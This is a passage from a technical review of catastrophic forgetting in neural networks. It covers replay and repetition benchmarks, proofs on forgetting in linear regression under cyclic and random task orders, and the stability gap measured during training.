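They also used the relation between frequency and accuracy to reduce the computation needed for replay. Standard replay treats every old class equally, although frequent classes need little replay. In their method, frequency replay, the network counts how often each class appears and replays only those that return every 10 to 100 tasks, leaving out rarer classes to save computation. It stores 200 images per class and replaces some of them each time the class returns.

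They tested it on 100 classes of Tiny ImageNet with ten classes per task. A different kind of image corruption, such as blur, fog or noise, affected each task, so that the network did not see exactly the same pictures again. Over 2,500 tasks, fine-tuning trains on 25,000 class visits. Frequency replay added 5,320 visits, or 21% more computation. Full replay of every class seen so far would have added 193,445 visits, or 774%. (Lesort and colleagues give 873%, but that figure is the total cost relative to fine-tuning, not the addition.)

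The experiment compared frequency replay with replay of randomly chosen classes using the same amount of computation, but did not include full replay. Frequency replay did better over ten runs (p = 0.04), which is fairly weak evidence from a single experiment. The method also saves only computation, not memory. At 200 images for each of 100 classes, the buffer holds 20,000 images, about two-fifths of the training set.

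### What happens when classes stop returning

In three further experiments, the set of classes that could appear changed partway through the sequence. In one, a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes for 500 tasks, and then half of the classes stopped appearing. The network forgot those classes slowly, over several hundred tasks, and the widest network seemed to retain them almost perfectly. Lesort and colleagues expected slow forgetting because the network already did well on the remaining classes, so the errors that drive weight changes were small.

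In another experiment, the network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes for 500 tasks and then on the other five for 500 more. The switch caused the kind of disruption seen in standard benchmarks, and the second five classes were harder to learn than the first five. Wider networks resisted forgetting somewhat better, but the advantage was less clear than before.

Being absent from training, then, does much less damage on its own than when combined with new material. Classes are often absent in the long SCoLe sequences, but no new ones appear after the early tasks. On CIFAR-100 with five classes per task, a given class has only a 0.6% chance of still being unseen after 100 tasks.

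The last experiment was a compromise between the two. Only ten CIFAR-100 classes were available at any time, and this window moved gradually through all 100 classes and back to the start in cycles of 50 to 500 tasks. Networks learned better when the cycle was short, but accuracy still rose over time with the longest cycle. Lesort and colleagues conclude that networks can reuse knowledge of classes they haven't seen for more than 200 tasks.

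### How close SCoLe is to joint training

A sceptic might object that SCoLe is just joint training with a poor shuffle. Joint training mixes all the classes in every batch, while SCoLe trains on a subset of classes at a time, in blocks of 10,000 images when each block has two CIFAR-10 classes. Over enough blocks, the network sees every class about equally often, as in joint training.

Lesort and colleagues measured how far a single task is from the full mixture with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For C of N classes, it is:

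D = log(N / C)

This divergence is the logarithm of the recurrence interval. For two digits out of ten it is log 5, or about 1.6 nats. A Split MNIST task has the same divergence because it also holds two digits out of ten. Each SCoLe task is therefore as lopsided as a standard one and gives the network as much opportunity to forget the other digits. The only difference is that digits return in later SCoLe tasks.

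SCoLe does approach joint training as the interval between a class's appearances shrinks, and accuracy falls as classes return less often. But joint training works because every batch balances the classes against one another. A SCoLe network trains on thousands of images without that balance and still improves over the sequence, which it couldn't do if each block erased what the network had learned from the others. Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that linear regression also forgets less when tasks return.

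Labels in SCoLe never change meaning. A picture of a cat is labelled "cat" in every task, so one set of weights can in principle solve all the tasks, as Lesort and colleagues acknowledge. Barnes and Underwood's human subjects had a harder problem, because the correct adjective for each cue changed between lists. SCoLe doesn't show what happens when old and new knowledge contradict each other.

The joint-training reference is also weak. Lesort and colleagues trained it without data augmentation (random changes to the images), and it reached 40% on CIFAR-100. Later studies of repetition, discussed below, report about 65% to 70% for joint training with networks of the ResNet-18 family. A low reference is easier to approach, so "half of joint-training accuracy" is a modest achievement. Lesort and colleagues also used Adam for the reference and masked SGD for the continual learner, so the ratio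 partly compares two optimisers.

In most of the experiments, the returning images were identical to the earlier ones. To check whether this mattered, the researchers applied a random corruption to the images in each task, using 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Accumulation slowed but didn't stop. With five passes per task instead of one, slightly altered images gave better results than exact copies.

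Which classes appear together matters more. When the researchers allowed only some of the possible class pairs to occur, accuracy fell. This agrees with Hess and colleagues' evidence on co-observation. Masking probably makes the problem worse, since it prevents any comparison with absent classes.

Finally, training on a long sequence can make a network less able to learn new tasks, which SCoLe's headline results do not show. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) built 2,000 two-class tasks from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, choosing pairs at random without repeating a pair. Each class appeared in four tasks on average, a recurrence interval of 500 tasks. The network gradually lost its ability to learn even though it got new output units for every task, so the output layer's bias towards recent classes was not the cause.

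A network accumulates knowledge only if it learns more than it forgets, so one that can no longer learn well will fail to accumulate knowledge even if it forgets little. SCoLe's replacement experiment may show this problem, since the network struggled with its second set of classes. The loss of learning ability may be reversible. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes much of it to a shrinking effective learning rate and reports that raising that rate again can restore the network's ability to learn useful features.

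### Benchmarks with repetition

Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, wrote two generators for streams in which new classes arrive while old ones return. One cuts a dataset into slots, each holding images from a single class, and puts K slots into each task, using every image exactly once. With MNIST and five tasks, K = 2 gives Split MNIST, and K = 10 gives five tasks that all contain every digit. Between these values, classes repeat more often as K increases.

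As K increased, replay's lead over the other methods shrank. All of them except LwF needed a lot of repetition to catch up. LwF, which stores no old images, quickly closed the gap on Tiny ImageNet and then overtook replay.

Their second generator makes streams of any length, in which each class has a set chance of returning in each task after its first appearance. They ran 500 tasks with a chance of 0.2, so a class returned once every five tasks on average. Replay was about 25 points ahead of plain fine-tuning after 100 tasks and about 7 points ahead after 500. Early in the stream, plain fine-tuning's accuracy on a class fell to zero as soon as a task did not include it. Later, the network kept more and more of its accuracy on absent classes. The first three blocks of the network soon stopped changing much, while the last two kept changing throughout. This fits the evidence from probes that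 forgetting is concentrated in the layers near the output.

Accuracy was much lower on rare classes. In another CIFAR-100 stream, 70% of the classes appeared in every task and the other 30% returned with a probability of only 0.1. At the end, plain fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 49.0% over all classes but only 7.3% on those missing from the current task. Replay raised accuracy on the missing classes to 34.5% when each class had an equal share of the buffer, and to 44.7% when rarer classes had a larger share.

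Lesort and colleagues had found over 40% for classes that returned at least every ten tasks. The difference may come from masking, which plain fine-tuning didn't use here, or from the 70 classes that appeared in every task and kept biasing the network towards them. The recurrence interval alone does not determine how much a network retains.

### Rankings that reverse

*Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition to design methods for streams with repetition. Each stream had 50 tasks of 2,000 CIFAR-100 images, and entrants could not store old images. The organisers also ran several established methods, then tested three of the finalists on a standard sequence of 20 tasks with five classes each and no repetition. They measured final accuracy over all 100 classes.

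| Method | With repetition | Without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (HAT-CIR) | 62.8% | 24.3% |
| Horde | 41.1% | 3.4% |
| DWGRNet | 40.9% | 7.6% |
| Replay, 2,000 images | 21.9% | 25.4% |
| EWC | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Joint training | 65.1% | 65.1% |

All three finalists beat replay by a wide margin when data repeated, but replay beat them all when it did not, leading the winning finalist by only one point. A researcher who tested these methods only on the standard benchmark, which has no repetition, would have picked replay.

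All three finalists used collections of networks, with each network trained on a different part of the stream. The winner trained two new networks on every task and then froze them. To score a class, it combined the outputs of the networks from the last three tasks that contained the class. It ended with 100 networks, while joint training used one, so the near tie between them is not a like-for-like comparison. The organisers suggest that such collections do well because repetition lets them train on each class alongside many different other classes.

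Plain fine-tuning reached only 7.8%, so returning data was not enough to make it work well within 50 tasks. This is consistent with the longer experiments, in which networks also forgot heavily at the start. Without masking, accumulation seems to need hundreds of tasks, and many real systems may not get that many. The next year's competition kept the repetition and added unlabelled images. *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation and Dynamic Self-Supervised Learning for Continual Learning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second-placed team used these images to stabilise its model's training.

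The clearest reversal comes from *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025), which compared methods that store no old images on two CIFAR-100 streams. In the standard stream, a network learned 50 classes and then ten tasks of five new classes each. In the other, it learned the first 50 classes from half of their images and then 99 tasks of up to 2,000 images, with every class, old or new, having a 15% chance of appearing in each task. The table gives accuracy on the classes seen so far, measured after each task and averaged over the sequence.

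| Method | No repetition | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| PRAKA | 63.1% | 43.1% |
| Horde | 62.9% | 54.4% |
| PASS | 62.1% | 30.2% |
| LwF | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| EWC | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) | 45.9% | 49.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 14.2% | 36.2% |
| Joint training | 73.9% | 69.8% |

PASS and PRAKA, two of the best methods on the standard stream, lost 32 and 20 points, while plain fine-tuning gained 22. By the last task, fine-tuning had reached 42.3%, against 20.4% for PASS and 30.6% for PRAKA. EWC and MAS, two similar weight-penalty methods, finished at about 55%, level with Horde, which Tscheschner and colleagues had designed for repetition. When the researchers extended the stream to 150 tasks, EWC and MAS kept improving and passed Horde.

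PASS and PRAKA keep a summary of each class's features and train the network to preserve its earlier outputs. Tscheschner and colleagues suspect that when a class arrives a few images at a time, the summary is inaccurate, and the method then preserves the error for the rest of the stream. Methods that did only one of these two things held up better.

The gains for plain fine-tuning and the weight-penalty methods depended on masking. When the network updated its outputs for all classes, including absent ones, its accuracy collapsed and it forgot classes in proportion to how long ago it had last trained on them. Masking therefore accounts for much of the gap between the 42.3% here and the 7.8% in the competition, although this network also had a head start from its first 50 classes.

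Besides adding repetition, the second stream had smaller tasks, ten times as many of them, and less data at the start. The methods also kept the settings chosen for the standard stream. These differences could explain some of the drop for PASS and PRAKA. Making some classes more likely to return than others, while keeping the average chance the same, changed most results by no more than about two points.

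### Recent work on what returns and how

*Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) held the image data fixed and varied only the order. It used 200 blocks of five images, with one class per block and 20 blocks per class. When the classes repeated in a fixed cycle, a plain network's accuracy on each class collapsed and recovered in every cycle. A small replay buffer made the drops shallower but did not remove them. Masking the absent classes could not have helped, because a softmax over one class always gives it a probability of 1, so the network would learn nothing. Seeing a class again every few blocks is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting when each block contains no other class to compare it with.

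*NeuMoSync* (2026), a paper about keeping networks adaptable, tested methods on a sequence in which only one task came back, every three tasks. It measured training accuracy on the returning task after two passes of training on it. Existing methods did not get worse from one return to the next but gained little, while the paper's own method kept improving. Because the network trained on the task before each measurement, the results reflect both what it had kept and how fast it could learn, and a flat curve doesn't separate the two.

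The recurrence interval, like measured forgetting, depends on where the experimenter draws the boundaries between tasks. Suppose each task has two of ten classes, so a class returns every 5 tasks on average. If the experimenter relabels each pair of neighbouring tasks as one, without changing the training, the interval falls to about 2.8. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), redrawing the boundaries in a stream of time-series data changed even the forecasting error of every method tested. Counting the training steps between two appearances, as Lesort and colleagues did for their cyclic window, would make intervals easier to compare across studies.

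When a language model returns to a problem, it also matters whether it sees a new solution or the same one. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) trained a small add-on (an adapter) to a language model to solve reasoning problems. When the model saw the same worked solution at every visit to a problem, it learned the skill, but later training on other material damaged it. In one of the gentler later stages, the extra loss was 13.1 points. Mixing in the model's own earlier training texts as 6.25% of each batch reduced this to 1.1 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Under harsher later training, the same replay helped but didn't prevent the damage. Giving the model a new correct solution at each visit prevented the damage in every later stage that continued training the same adapter, but required up to eight solutions per problem instead of one.

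## Why repetition and random order limit forgetting: the linear case

The experiments on returning classes show that networks can accumulate knowledge without replay, but they do not explain why. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) give a proof for linear models in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* They worked out how badly a model can forget under plain fine-tuning on a sequence of regression tasks when the tasks return in a cycle, at random or never.

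A linear model multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results, so f(x) = w · x. Each task consists of a matrix X, with one input per row, and a vector y of correct answers. The model is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than a task has independent examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit each task exactly. Training starts with all weights at zero. Gradient descent runs on one task until its error reaches zero, then moves to the next without access to the old data.

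Evron and colleagues assume that at least one setting of the weights, w*, fits every task. Their example is a pedestrian detector trained in one country at a time, where the landscape changes but the definition of a pedestrian stays the same.

### Each fit is a projection

Gradient descent changes a linear model's weights only along the directions of the inputs it trains on. It therefore stops at the exact solution nearest to where it started:

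w_t = w_{t−1} + X_t⁺ (y_t − X_t w_{t−1})

X_t and y_t are the data for the task at step t. X_t⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X_t, which gives the smallest change in the weights that fits the task. Since w* fits this task too, y_t equals X_t w*. Substituting this and subtracting w* from both sides gives:

w_t − w* = P_t (w_{t−1} − w*), where P_t = I − X_t⁺ X_t

The matrix P_t is a projection that removes the part of the error w − w* that affects the current task and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights that fit a task form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface through w*, and training moves the current weights to the nearest point on that surface.

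A projection never lengthens a vector, so the distance to w* never grows. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, use Pythagoras' theorem to state by how much it shrinks:

‖w_t − w*‖² = ‖w_{t−1} − w*‖² − ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖²

The further the weights move, the closer they get to a solution of all the tasks, even when the move makes the model much worse at an old task. An accuracy matrix would show the drop in accuracy on the old task but not the progress toward a shared solution.

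The equation also limits how wrong the model can be about the task it is about to learn. Evron and colleagues scale the data so that the error on a task is at most the squared distance from the current weights to that task's solutions, and they assume that w* has length at most 1. The squared steps then sum to at most 1, and so do the errors the model makes on each task just before training on it. Over 1,000 tasks, these errors average at most 0.001.

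That limit holds for any task order, but it applies only to upcoming tasks. A model can do well on every next task while doing badly on all the earlier ones. When tasks repeat, the upcoming tasks are also old tasks, so the model can't stay badly wrong about them for long.

### A definition of catastrophic forgetting

Evron and colleagues measure forgetting after k fits as the average squared error on all the tasks the model has trained on:

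F(k) = (1/k) Σ_t ‖X_t w_k − y_t‖²

The error on each task was zero just after training, so F(k) is the average increase in error since then. It resembles backward transfer with the sign reversed and error in place of accuracy. With the scaling above, it lies between 0 and 1.

They then take the worst-case forgetting over all task collections that satisfy their assumptions. For a given task order, forgetting is catastrophic if this worst case does not approach zero as k goes to infinity.

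This formal definition differs greatly from the everyday use of the term. A model that loses nearly everything in its first five tasks has not forgotten catastrophically if its forgetting would approach zero over a longer sequence, so a benchmark that stops after ten tasks cannot test whether forgetting is catastrophic in this sense. The definition also applies to an order of tasks, not to a particular model or dataset.

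### Two tasks at an angle

The smallest example has two weights and two tasks of one example each. Each task's solutions form a line, and the lines cross at w* at an angle θ. In the worst case, the starting error lies along the first line and has length 1, so the first fit removes none of it. The second fit projects the error onto the second line, shortening it to cos θ. The model is now cos θ sin θ from the first line, so its squared error on the first task is cos²θ sin²θ. Its error on the second task is zero, so forgetting, averaged over the two tasks, is half of this.

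If training keeps alternating between the two tasks, each further fit multiplies the length of the error by cos θ again. After k fits, or k/2 passes through both tasks, forgetting is at most:

½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) (1 − cos²θ)

The table gives this bound for three angles.

| Angle between the tasks | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.0146 | 0.0138 | 0.0129 | 0.0114 |
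| 45° | 0.1250 | 0.0313 | 0.0078 | 0.0005 |
| 80° | 0.0146 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

After one pass, the model forgets more than eight times as much on tasks at 45° as on tasks at 10°. By the third pass the order has reversed, and after five passes the model forgets more than 20 times as much on the tasks at 10°. Similar tasks interfere little at first, but for the same reason each fit makes little progress towards w*. A test that stops after one pass therefore ranks the two cases in the opposite order from a longer test. It also can't distinguish 10° from 80°, although the model forgets almost nothing at 80° on the second pass.

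Tasks with more examples have several angles between them, and the bound is the largest value of the formula over those angles. The model is guaranteed to forget nothing after one pass, whatever the answers y, only if every angle is 0° or 90°. Evron and colleagues note that this matches an earlier experiment on deep networks, which forgot little when tasks were either very similar or very different.

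When two tasks are repeated, forgetting cannot stay high, whatever the angle between them. The angle that causes the most forgetting shrinks from 45° after one pass to about 18° after five, and forgetting at that angle falls roughly as 1/(2e(k − 1)). Forgetting can be low even when the model is far from w*. With an angle of 1°, the squared distance to w* is still 97% of its starting value after 50 passes, yet forgetting is only about 0.00015.

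### Adversarial, cyclic and random orders

If each task appears only once, an adversary can choose tasks that make the model forget almost everything. For example, the solution sets of 91 tasks could be lines through w*, each turned by 1° from the one before, so that the last is perpendicular to the first. Each fit after the first multiplies the length of the error by cos 1°, which is almost 1. By the end, the error has turned through 90° and kept 98.6% of its length, and the squared error on the first task is 0.97.

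The average over all 91 tasks is only about half that, because the later lines are close to the last one. Evron and colleagues raise the average by placing most of the tasks close to the first. With k tasks arranged this way, worst-case forgetting comes within a constant times 1/√k of the maximum. The model does very well on each new task just before training on it, because neighbouring tasks are so alike.

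Returning tasks rule this out. When T tasks (three or more) repeat in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting after k fits, with k above T², lies in this range:

T²/(24ek) ≤ worst-case F(k) ≤ the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k)

Here d is the number of weights and r is the largest number of independent examples in any task. Both upper limits approach zero as the cycle repeats, so a cyclic order never causes catastrophic forgetting in the paper's sense, though forgetting may take a very long time to fade. With ten tasks, the upper limit T²/√k does not drop below 1 until the model has gone through the cycle 1,000 times. By then the lower limit is about 0.00015, so the two limits are still far apart.

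Later work has narrowed the range. Kong and colleagues proved a limit proportional to T³/k that does not depend on the number of weights. When each task has one example, training is the same as Kaczmarz's 1937 procedure for solving linear equations. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) tightened the limits for that case in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*.

In theory, random order limits forgetting better than a cycle does. If each task is drawn at random from the collection, with repeats allowed, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r̄)/k, where r̄ is the average number of independent examples per task. This bound does not depend on the number of tasks in the collection. Evron and colleagues also simulated 128 tasks chosen so that forgetting under cyclic order would reach their lower bound, and the model forgot less when the order was random.

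When each task is drawn uniformly at random from the collection, the model's expected error on the next task equals its average error over all the tasks. The errors on upcoming tasks add up to at most 1, so the model's average error over the collection, averaged over a run of k tasks, is at most 1/k in expectation. Proving a similar bound for the final model is harder, because this argument only bounds the average over the run.

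### Random order without repetition

The argument about upcoming tasks depends on their resembling the earlier ones, which does not require any task to appear twice. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, separated the two effects by shuffling a list of tasks and training on each task once. They proved that expected forgetting still approaches zero as the list grows:

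expected F(k) ≤ the smaller of 7/(k − 1)^(1/4) and (d − r̄ + 1)/(k − 1)

When the length of w* and the scale of the data are both 1, the worst possible error is 0.5, because the 2025 paper halves the squared error. The first limit falls below that only after about 38,000 tasks. The second is better for small models. With 100 weights and ten independent examples per task, it does so after about 180 tasks. Tsipory and colleagues cite a stronger result from Attia and colleagues, also from 2025, in which the average error falls as 1/√k with or without repetition.

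Popular benchmarks such as Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100 already use random order. The 2025 paper points out that, on a long enough sequence, this could stop even plain fine-tuning from forgetting, which would make it harder to tell what a method against forgetting has contributed. Evron and colleagues suggest that gradually changing data would make a harder and more realistic test. The usual 5 to 20 tasks are far too few for their first limit to guarantee anything, so the theory does not predict mild forgetting on these short benchmarks.

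### How fast forgetting can vanish

No method can guarantee an average error that falls faster than 1/k under random draws, because a model cannot know about tasks it has not yet seen. For a time, only methods that hold the weights back came close to this rate. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, added a penalty on changing the weights, so that each step minimises:

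½ ‖X_t w − y_t‖² + (λ_t/2) ‖w − w_{t−1}‖²

With a well-chosen fixed penalty strength λ, the average error falls as (log k)/k. If the strength increases from task to task, the error falls as 1/k. In the schedule for 1,000 tasks, the penalty on the last task is about 500 times as strong as on the first, so the model changes freely on early tasks but barely at all on late ones. Taking fewer and fewer gradient steps per task achieves the same rate without a penalty. The drawback is that the model no longer fits each new task exactly, which Chaudhry and colleagues would count as intransigence.

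Levinstein and colleagues left open whether plain training could match this rate. Dereziński and Dong improved the rate for plain training to 1/k^(3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026), then showed that it can match the earlier rate by reaching 1/k in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). In October, Schliserman and Koren gave a simpler proof in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) and showed that expected forgetting is at most 10/k.

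The table compares the limits on average error over the whole collection under random draws. All are in the halved units, where the worst possible value is 0.5.

| Training | Proved by | Limit after k tasks | After 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Evron and colleagues (2025) | 2/k^(1/4) | 0.36 |
| Plain | Attia and colleagues (2025) | 6.5/√k | 0.21 |
| Fixed penalty | Levinstein and colleagues | 5 (ln k)/k | 0.035 |
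| Growing penalty | Levinstein and colleagues | 20/(k + 1) | 0.020 |
| Plain | Schliserman and Koren | 4.5/(k + 1) | 0.0045 |

These worst-case guarantees show that a linear model can reach the best possible rate without any mechanism to prevent forgetting. They do not show which method forgets least on ordinary data. Schliserman and Koren's proof requires tasks to be drawn independently, so it covers draws from an endless supply of different tasks, where none repeats, but not a shuffled list in which each task appears exactly once.

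### Choosing the next task

Since longer steps bring the weights closer to w*, an experimenter who controls the order might always pick the task whose solutions are furthest from the current weights. This order, which Tsipory and colleagues call greedy, tends to put dissimilar tasks next to each other, unlike the adversarial sequence of slowly turning lines, in which neighboring tasks are similar.

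Greedy order works well on average. In simulations with 50 random regression tasks, it reduced the average error faster than random order. It also beat random order when one linear classifier was trained in sequence on 50 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-100, using features from a frozen network already trained on CIFAR-100. That experiment also used a penalty on changing the weights, however.

In the worst case, however, greedy order can fail badly if each task appears only once. For any number of weights d of at least 30, Tsipory and colleagues construct d − 1 tasks on which greedy order leaves a final average error of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d), where the maximum is 1. This bound is about 0.125 for 1,000 weights and 999 tasks, and it does not shrink as both numbers grow. In a shuffled order, the expected error on such collections approaches zero as they grow.

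If greedy order can return to earlier tasks, this failure disappears and the average error falls at least as fast as 1/k^(1/3). In simulations on random data, repetition helped greedy order but hurt random order. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that this is because a single greedy pass uses up the most dissimilar tasks early, whereas repetition in random order only reduces the number of different tasks the model sees. The pattern did not hold in their CIFAR-100 experiment. They also propose starting with greedy order and switching to random order once the steps become short, which keeps the guarantees of random order. In simulations, this did better than random order but worse than greedy order.

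### What this leaves open for deep networks

In the SCoLe experiments, forgetting in deep networks also shrank over long random sequences, but the theorems do not explain this. All the results above assume that one setting of the weights fits every task, which rules out contradictory tasks such as Barnes and Underwood's two word lists. All but the results on penalties and limited steps also assume that training on each task continues until the error is zero. The results measure error on the training data, so they do not address test accuracy.

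The theory's most serious restriction is that it covers only linear models. A linear model can take its inputs from a frozen network, as in the CIFAR-100 experiment, but training never changes the features that network produces. The theory therefore describes forgetting in something like an output layer, not the loss of features that Hess and colleagues measured. Very wide networks can behave almost linearly during training, which is the usual argument for applying such results more broadly.

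Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the projection argument to networks of any depth in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. They studied classification with a very weak penalty on changing the weights. Training on each task again projects the weights onto the set that solves it, which here contains the weights that classify every example with a sufficient margin. But these sets can be curved or in several pieces, so there may be more than one nearest solution, and training on one task can move the network further from a solution to all of them.

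They show that forgetting can then be catastrophic with just two tasks and four weights. Their model computes a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a = u₁² − v₁² and b = u₂² − v₂², and u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂ are the weights. Each task has a single example, and the output must be at least 1 on both. The inputs are close to (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Setting a to about 9 would solve both tasks. But starting from weights of zero, the nearest solution to the first task sets b to about 1, and the nearest solution to the second then changes b to about −1. Training keeps switching b between these values forever and never changes a. Repeating or reordering the tasks does not help. The same failure occurs for a range of similar data.

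Schliserman and colleagues also prove that if a network starts close enough to a joint solution, forgetting falls exponentially under both random and cyclic orders. They suggest that this could apply to large pre-trained models, which often do fairly well on new tasks before any fine-tuning. The guaranteed rate is usually worse for deeper networks, and the proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ordinary ReLU.

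## Forgetting that reverses while training continues

The accuracy matrix and the theorems on linear regression both describe a model only at the end of each task. Between those points, a network's performance on old material can collapse and then recover, so an experimenter may measure severe forgetting at one step and hardly any a little later.

### A drop that end-of-task scores miss

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step. In their main experiments the networks used replay, with half of each batch coming from the new task and half from a store of old images. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply in the first steps of a new task and then partly recovered before the task ended, a pattern they called the stability gap.

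Average minimum accuracy is the lowest accuracy that the network reached on each old task at any scored step after learning it, averaged over the old tasks. It depends on how often the network is scored. On Split MNIST, it was 73.0% with scoring at every step, 77.4% with scoring every ten steps, and 91.3% with scoring every 100. Each task lasted roughly 500 steps, so most of the drop occurred and reversed within 100 steps. Scoring frequency makes less difference on harder benchmarks. On Split MiniImageNet, with 20 tasks, final average accuracy was 32.9%, while average minimum accuracy was 0.5% with scoring at every step and still only 3.6% with scoring every 1,000.

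The gap between final and minimum accuracy also widens as tasks become less alike. De Lange and colleagues made three tasks from MNIST by rotating the digits further each time. Rotating them by 80 degrees per task instead of 10 lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points and average minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

They explain the gap by splitting each update into two parts:

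g = a · g_new + (1 − a) · g_old

Here g_new is the gradient on the new task's images, g_old is the gradient on the stored images, and a sets the balance between them. When a new task starts, the network has already fitted the stored images, so their loss and g_old are both close to zero. The first steps therefore follow the new data almost alone. These steps damage the old tasks and raise the loss on the stored images, so g_old grows until replay begins to repair the damage. On this account, replay works partly by reteaching old knowledge that the network has lost.

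Methods that store no images have the same weakness. At the first step of a new task, neither the weights nor the outputs have changed, so the penalties in EWC and LwF have no gradient. De Lange and colleagues found a stability gap with both methods, even when each task had its own output layer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which uses stored images to block any update that would raise the loss on old tasks, had a larger gap than ordinary replay. The explanation based on gradient size fits this method less well, because the blocking depends on the direction of the gradients.

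Plain fine-tuning has no g_old at all. On Split MNIST it lost up to 86 points within ten steps and did not regain them.

### The gap when no data are missing

Keeping all the old images does not remove the drop, so replaying too few of them cannot be its only cause. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) added new classes task by task while the network went on training on everything it had seen so far. They compared three common optimisers with their own method.

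| Optimiser | Split MNIST, final | Split MNIST, average minimum | Split CIFAR-10, final | Split CIFAR-10, average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 99.0% | 72.5% | 89.4% | 52.8% |
| Adam | 99.1% | 71.0% | 90.3% | 63.5% |
| SGD without momentum | 99.0% | 95.9% | 89.5% | 68.7% |
| Their method | 99.0% | 97.6% | 90.6% | 79.5% |

The minimum scores differ by up to 27 points, although the final scores are nearly the same. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues attribute much of the gap to momentum, which carries the weights past the point where they should change direction when the data change. Lesort and colleagues also suspected that momentum causes interference at task switches.

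Their own method multiplies the weights by a factor that rises when the network is uncertain and then decays. This makes each update larger but the loss less sensitive to it. When they used the same signal only to raise the learning rate, they got the largest gap of any variant they tried, so larger steps alone don't help.

The size of the drop also depended on what the new classes looked like. The first task in Split CIFAR-10 consists of two kinds of vehicle. Accuracy on it held up fairly well while the network learned animals, then dipped again when the last task added two more kinds of vehicle. On the rotated digits, by contrast, greater difference between tasks did more harm, probably because those tasks share the same ten labels, whereas in Split CIFAR-10 the network must give different labels to similar images of old and new vehicles.

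Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the gap in networks that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their tasks were versions of two simple balancing problems, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Each version applied a different rotation to the network's input but kept the physics and rewards the same. They tested four algorithms with 50 random seeds each and scored every task every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps after a switch. Although the networks kept training on all earlier tasks in equal proportion, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one switch with every algorithm, then recovered partly or fully.

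Pusch and colleagues then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the weights from before and after training on a new task. For two of the algorithms, these networks did about as well on the first task as the networks at either end of the line, so there was a path that avoided the temporary drop in performance, but training followed a different one. For the other two algorithms, performance dropped along the line as well as during training.

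If the first one-sided steps cause the damage, a more gradual switch should help. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this by raising the weight of the new task's examples from zero over a fixed number of steps. The temporary drop was substantially smaller than with an abrupt switch.

Language models show a similar curve when they continue pre-training on a new subject. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports this for models of several sizes trained on medical text. Their performance on medical tasks first fell and then rose, even as they got steadily better at predicting medical Wikipedia pages. The drop was in the subject they were learning, so it isn't the usual forgetting of an earlier task.

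### How much of the gap lies in the output layer

In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) asked which part of the network causes the drop. They trained a ResNet-18 with replay on CIFAR-100 in five tasks and classified images from the same features in two ways. The first used the network's ordinary output layer. The second assigned each image to the class whose average features were nearest, recomputing the averages from all the training images seen so far.

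As a share of the accuracy before the new task, the drop was 54.0% with the output layer and 13.9% with the class averages. On 100 ImageNet classes, also split into five tasks, the figures were 61.6% and 28.8%. The features therefore retained much of the information that the output layer could not use during the drop.

The test may make the features look more stable than they are. Its class averages are recomputed from all the old images as the features change, so they adapt much as a newly trained probe does. When Łapacz and colleagues used only the 2,000 stored images to compute the averages, the drop on CIFAR-100 rose to 23.9%, still less than half the drop for the output layer. They also tested only at the end of each pass through the data, so they could have missed a brief drop early in the first pass.

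### Recovery before the data return

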